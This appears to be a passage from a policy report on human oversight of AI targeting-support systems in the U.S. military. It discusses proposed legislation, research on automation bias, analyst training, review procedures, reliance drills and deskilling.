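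A common remedy is to name one accountable person in advance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose this for every engagement in which AI generated the target, together with careful human review at each stage and logs of the software's reasoning. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, would make a "designated commander" answer for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. That commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The military would also have to keep records detailed enough for later review and check its training and doctrine every quarter.

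Naming someone prevents responsibility from getting lost among analysts, engineers and boards. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over the weapon, who may be a general several levels above the people reviewing targets. The Iran campaign averaged 342 strikes a day, which would leave that officer about four minutes per strike, even without sleep. Such a general could answer for the rules and staffing but could not judge every strike.

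### Proposals in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights but cannot advance bills, held a hearing on these questions on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. According to Oliverio, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

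Most of the legislation before Congress would require human approval for lethal force but little else. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In July three House members from both parties proposed requiring a human to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026).

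A rule of this kind matters for autonomous weapons but would change little in a headquarters that uses an AI-DSS. A person already makes the final decision there but, according to an analysis in Just Security, may simply defer to the machine. Schiff's bill goes further because it covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. But it too applies only to a "weapon system", and the Pentagon could argue that Maven is not one.

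Two proposals deal with the problem more directly. ARI is campaigning for safeguards that would give the person who approves a target "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Congress would have to define "enough", perhaps by requiring the military to report how long reviews take and which sources officers open. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

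Outside groups have continued to press Congress since the hearing. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include safeguards for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the defence bill. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for members to ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

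The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a compromise text of the defence bill dated 8 December. Its research title includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems and a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem", but no section heading in that title mentions Directive 3000.09 or human approval of targets. The House committee's wording could still be in a later title, where Congress often puts AI policy. Even if the wording becomes law, the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself and could again choose the word "appropriate".

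## Training and operating procedures against over-reliance

Under a guideline that requires "appropriate" judgement, each headquarters has to decide what its reviewers should do. Researchers have tested several methods, including arguing against the machine's conclusion, making a judgement before seeing it, experiencing its failures in training and being held accountable for the result. Most of these reduced over-reliance in at least one trial, but none eliminated it. Other common proposals, such as limits on reviews per person or retraining after a software update, are based on related research rather than these trials.

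### What trials have found

A 2026 dissertation on military cyber-intelligence compared three methods with a control group in an experiment with 156 participants. The methods were adversarial questioning, in which people challenge the machine's conclusion and look for ways it could be wrong; thinking up alternative scenarios; and using an aid for reasoning about probabilities. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

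With about 39 people per method, the true gain could plausibly be from 8 to 18 points. The dissertation's abstract does not identify the participants as serving analysts or give the extra time each method took. That time matters because five more minutes on each of 200 nominations a day adds nearly 17 staff hours.

Telling people to check an automated aid seems to reduce over-reliance much less than also teaching them about the errors it can lead to. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, students who were told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group was also taught about commission errors (following wrong instructions) and omission errors (missing events the aid did not flag), and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer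 than the first group but still more than two in five. The type of briefing made no difference to omission errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80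 percent missed that fault too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second group had from the training. In a targeting cell, the first failure might be a strike on a home, so it is much better for operators to experience that failure in a classroom.

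What the students learned was narrow, however. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74 percent of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. They had learned to watch for missing alarms but not to doubt a diagnosis. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse in 2006, when students who experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. A course for target analysts would therefore need to include each kind of failure separately, such as a wrong label, a missing vehicle and an out-of-date report. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so they needed help with interpreting evidence rather than a reminder to look. (The groups had only about a dozen students each, so all these percentages are rough.)

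Another approach is to add a cognitive forcing function at the moment of decision, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, like a surgeon's checklist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after choosing for themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, though people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

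These methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. One possible reason is that nobody can see in a case file who will become violent, whereas people can usually recognise the bread on a plate. If so, deciding first will help an analyst identify a visible vehicle more than it will help one judge what is happening inside a building.

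Trials with online workers may also overstate how much a remedy for over-reliance would help a headquarters, because experts may show less bias to begin with. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that five of the nine studies in its 2025 collection that detected automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that detected none used experts on tasks that fitted their own work.

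### Does it help to hold people accountable?

The trials only partly support the idea that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students. But a conscientious person may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling need not be the cause.

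*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result. In the experiment, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using a decision aid that was right 60 percent of the time for some and 80 percent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable. The task resembles military work, though the groups were small.

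BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which showing people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that the final decision was theirs did not. Payment may work better than a reminder. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with an AI's assistance, reports an experiment in which payment raised the share of faulty answers that people overrode from 20 to 42 percent, still less than half.

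Requiring a designated commander for every strike, as Senator Schiff's bill would, may therefore help investigators after a strike more than it improves analysts' habits.

### What each role needs to learn

A generic AI course would teach analysts, planners and generals the same things, although they can make quite different mistakes. The exercises in the table are suggestions.

| Role | What the person needs to learn | An exercise that would test it |
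|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where the model fails, how old each input is and what a confidence score means | Sort 50 labelled images from clear, dusty and snowy days, and pick out the labels that need a closer look |
| Staff officer | How to trace a claim to its source and ask questions that do not assume the answer | Find the report that a machine-written summary left out |
| Commander | How to set thresholds and tempo, and ask what nobody has checked | Run a target board that has more nominations than its staff can review |

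An operator may read a model's confidence score of 0.9 as a nine in ten chance that the label is right. That might hold for the developer's test images, but in a dust storm perhaps only seven in ten such labels are right. The operator needs to know how accurate the model has been in local conditions, and needs practice in noticing when conditions have changed.

The way staff officers word a question affects a language model's answer. If an officer asks for evidence that a building is a command post, the model will probably find some. Asking what the building is used for, and what would show that it is a home, is more likely to turn up contrary evidence. Officers also need to recognise when two reports come from the same source, because agreement between them then proves little.

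Commanders rarely need to interpret an image, but they decide how much time other people have to do so. Six analysts who need 20 minutes per nomination can review 18 an hour. If the software produces 60 an hour, the commander can add analysts, raise the score a target needs to reach the queue, leave some targets alone or knowingly accept lighter checks. Raising the score excludes some real targets as well as doubtful ones. At the approval meeting, asking "What have we not checked?" is also more useful than asking "Has this been checked?", which is easy to answer with a yes.

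### Courses and requirements today

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, including those who study English or politics, and its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". According to Kahn and colleagues, the programme moves from basic concepts to practical use and covers how to work with AI tools responsibly. The academy's cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets also had their own reason to take the task seriously, because they could expect to use such systems in combat. A better test would give new cadets the aircraft task on arrival, teach a random half of them about AI in the first term, and test everyone again before the other half took the course.

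The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy divides personnel into six groups according to whether they lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. The "employ" group is very broad, since it includes both a clerk who uses AI to draft letters and an analyst who uses it to confirm targets. The strategy's training combines online courses, small live classes and a final project at work. The Political Declaration on military AI names automation bias as a subject for training, but the 2026 dissertation found that only two of the 30 government oversight documents it examined explicitly addressed it.

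Several people have proposed more specific courses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would train the technical staff who maintain the systems as well as operators and commanders. *Bias Vs. Bots* outlines officer training built around a fictional operation, Broken Signal, in which information is missing, distorted or shaped by the enemy. This would suit staff officers well, because the hard part is deciding what to believe. These are recommendations rather than test results.

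### One nomination, from first look to hold

Training prepares people to notice errors, and procedures give them the time and information to do it. In a hypothetical case, software nominates a brick building at the edge of a town as a workshop where the enemy assembles attack drones, with a score of 0.91. The drone makers left five weeks ago, and a charity now stores flour there and hands it out to residents.

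The headquarters requires analysts to record their own judgement before they see the machine's nomination. The screen first shows the building and recent video but hides the label and the score. After four minutes the analyst writes, "Depot. Vans loading sacks at night. Purpose unclear," and the nomination then appears. The note gives the analyst something to compare with the machine's answer and lets the next officer see that the two differ. For 200 nominations a day, this step takes about 13 staff hours. The meal experiment supports it, but the study of violence risk suggests it may fail when the evidence is hard to judge. People can also become too attached to their first answer. Israeli personnel were already reluctant to act on intelligence from a machine, and this step could make them reject more nominations that are sound.

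The analyst then reads the *source date* beside each claim. The video is three days old, but the word "workshop" comes from a telephone call the enemy made 38 days ago. A single date for the whole file would have hidden this. Reading the dates takes a minute. Most of the work falls on engineers, who have to keep a date attached to every fact as programs merge and summarise reports.

Showing the date of the intelligence is more useful than giving a general warning. Skitka's reminders to verify had no effect, perhaps because they appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Reading a date takes very little effort. But officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike,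 so intelligence older than a set limit should stop the nomination until someone deals with the problem.

For buildings, the headquarters also requires *a second independent source*. The analyst finds an allied report that describes the place as a drone workshop, but the report cites the same telephone call, so it is not independent. Suppose each of two sources wrongly identifies a civilian building as military one time in ten. Both will be wrong about one time in a hundred if they are independent, but still one time in ten if the second copied the first.

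The dissertation gives some support for combining different kinds of checks. In 50 exercises with attacking and defending teams, analysts alone detected an average of 46 percent of attacks, software alone detected 39 percent, and the two together detected 71 percent. If each had detected attacks independently of the other, the combined figure would have been about 67 percent, so people and software seem to have caught largely different attacks. In Skitka's pairs, by contrast, the second student watched the same screen as the first and made no measurable difference.

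The analyst searches for the second source for 15 minutes and finds nothing independent, then puts the nomination on hold and requests a midday drone flight. The drone's pictures show people with handcarts queuing for flour, and the staff remove the building from the list. If the workshop had still been there, the half-day delay might have let another batch of attack drones leave. A strict two-source rule would also protect any real workshop that only one source had reported.

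### Checking the reviewers

The analyst had 20 minutes for the building because the headquarters caps reviews at 20 nominations per person per shift. Without a cap, a longer queue means less time for each target. Under this rule, 200 nominations require ten analysts. If more arrive, the commander has to find more analysts or leave some targets unreviewed, and therefore not strike them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI improved participants' performance overall and put the frequency of automation bias at about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe, with people's answers moving closer to the AI's wrong ones. The experiment produced few cases of bias, so it could have missed an effect on frequency. A cap on nominations can't help if analysts hurry through their 20 in an hour.

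*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes tests in which investigators insert a deliberate mistake into a machine's output and see whether the user notices. In one test of this kind, a headquarters planted a warehouse target nomination based on four-month-old evidence, and the analyst approved it. The mistake should be neither obvious nor trivial, and investigators have to assess the risks beforehand and repair any harm afterwards. In targeting, it must be impossible for a false nomination to lead to a strike. Testing people in a simulator is safer, but they may behave differently there.

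Planting one error in every 20 nominations takes up 5 percent of the review time. If an analyst catches 24 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent, so a commander should not read much into one bad week. The headquarters should also plant sound nominations to identify analysts who reject everything. These drills are a proposal. The closest trial described above is the life-support experiment, which suggests that planted errors would help analysts notice similar mistakes but not necessarily different ones, so the headquarters should vary the errors.

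The software also keeps a log of overrides and approvals, with the analyst's first note, the sources opened and the time spent. If analysts reject a third of the nominations from one district, the staff have reason to check the model's performance there. Memory is a poor substitute for this log, since pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

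A log can make over-reliance worse if officers have to write a reason only when they disagree with the machine, because agreeing then takes less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Approving a nomination should therefore take as many clicks and words as rejecting it.

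In this case, several recent nominations in the log relied on old telephone calls because a software update the week before had made the program search further back in the archive. The headquarters now makes reviewers *requalify after an update* by working through 50 known cases, including the new version's typical mistakes. At five minutes a case, this takes just over four hours per person, or 125 hours for 30 reviewers. No headquarters could do that every week. The headquarters could instead run each new version on a fixed set of cases and retrain reviewers only when the errors have changed. The evidence for retraining after updates is indirect. Students who had learned to expect one kind of failure were no better prepared for another, and an update can replace familiar failures with new ones.

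### Loss of skill and of moral judgement

An analyst who has never studied raw video will learn little from a four-minute first look. Deskilling, or losing an ability through lack of use, would therefore weaken most of these procedures.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from medicine. They studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths 28 percent of the time before the system arrived and 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

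Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises officers' research on the same problem. Justin Gates cites Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after the aircraft lost its airspeed data. The pilots were ill-equipped to take over by hand. Michael Brode recommends practice with and without automation, so that operators learn what a system can do, when to override it and how to work if it fails. One day a month without the software would take about 5 percent of a staff's working time and would also prepare the staff for jamming and cyber-attacks.

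Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, are more concerned about moral judgement. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right in a particular situation, which people acquire by deliberating and acting. They argue that this ability may weaken if officers routinely accept a machine's recommendation, even while their decisions improve. They do not want officers to reject AI, and add that someone who habitually ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

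The argument is plausible for decisions that software turns into routine. Suppose an officer spends six months approving strikes whose estimated civilian deaths are always below the limit. The officer may sign hundreds of approvals without once having to decide how many deaths would be too many. But officers did not necessarily deliberate well before they had software, and some may use the time it saves to think harder. Ringquist and Thompson present a philosophical argument without measurements.

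Researchers could test whether long experience of the system affects officers' reasoning by giving the same difficult case to officers with and without that experience. Lawyers and former commanders would then assess the reasoning without knowing which group each officer belonged to. In the meantime, a staff could practise on cases that come without a machine's estimate. Each officer would decide, write down the reasons and then discuss them with a military lawyer. William Edwards, another officer in the Air University collection, proposes joint training with lawyers for the crews of remotely piloted aircraft.

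### Do the checks give up the speed?

Armed forces buy these systems largely to act faster, so a commander may reasonably ask why the staff should spend the time saved on checks. For a planned target in a 72-hour cycle, 20 minutes of checking need not delay anything, but it does require enough analysts.

The first look and the source dates can reduce the staff time needed by showing which nominations need a full check. If all 200 get the five-minute first look and date check, and only the 50 with old evidence or a disagreement between analyst and machine get the 15-minute search, the day's work falls from about 67 staff hours to 29. A recently placed decoy could still deceive both analyst and machine, so staff should also run the full check on a few of the other 150, chosen at random.

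Early gains in speed may also be misleading. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, its users were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A headquarters that measures only speed in the first month would miss this problem.

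The objection is stronger when checks reduce accuracy as well as taking time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse. BrainFacts describes a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, so eliminating it would have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. A check that did this but also lost a quarter of the accuracy gained from AI would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were with AI and no check.

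The four-minute first look is too long when a launcher will fire in two minutes. The staff can do some of the work in advance by finding out which vehicles civilians use in the area, testing the model on launchers in that terrain and agreeing which warning signs will stop a strike. An officer can then look for two or three of those signs before the launcher fires.
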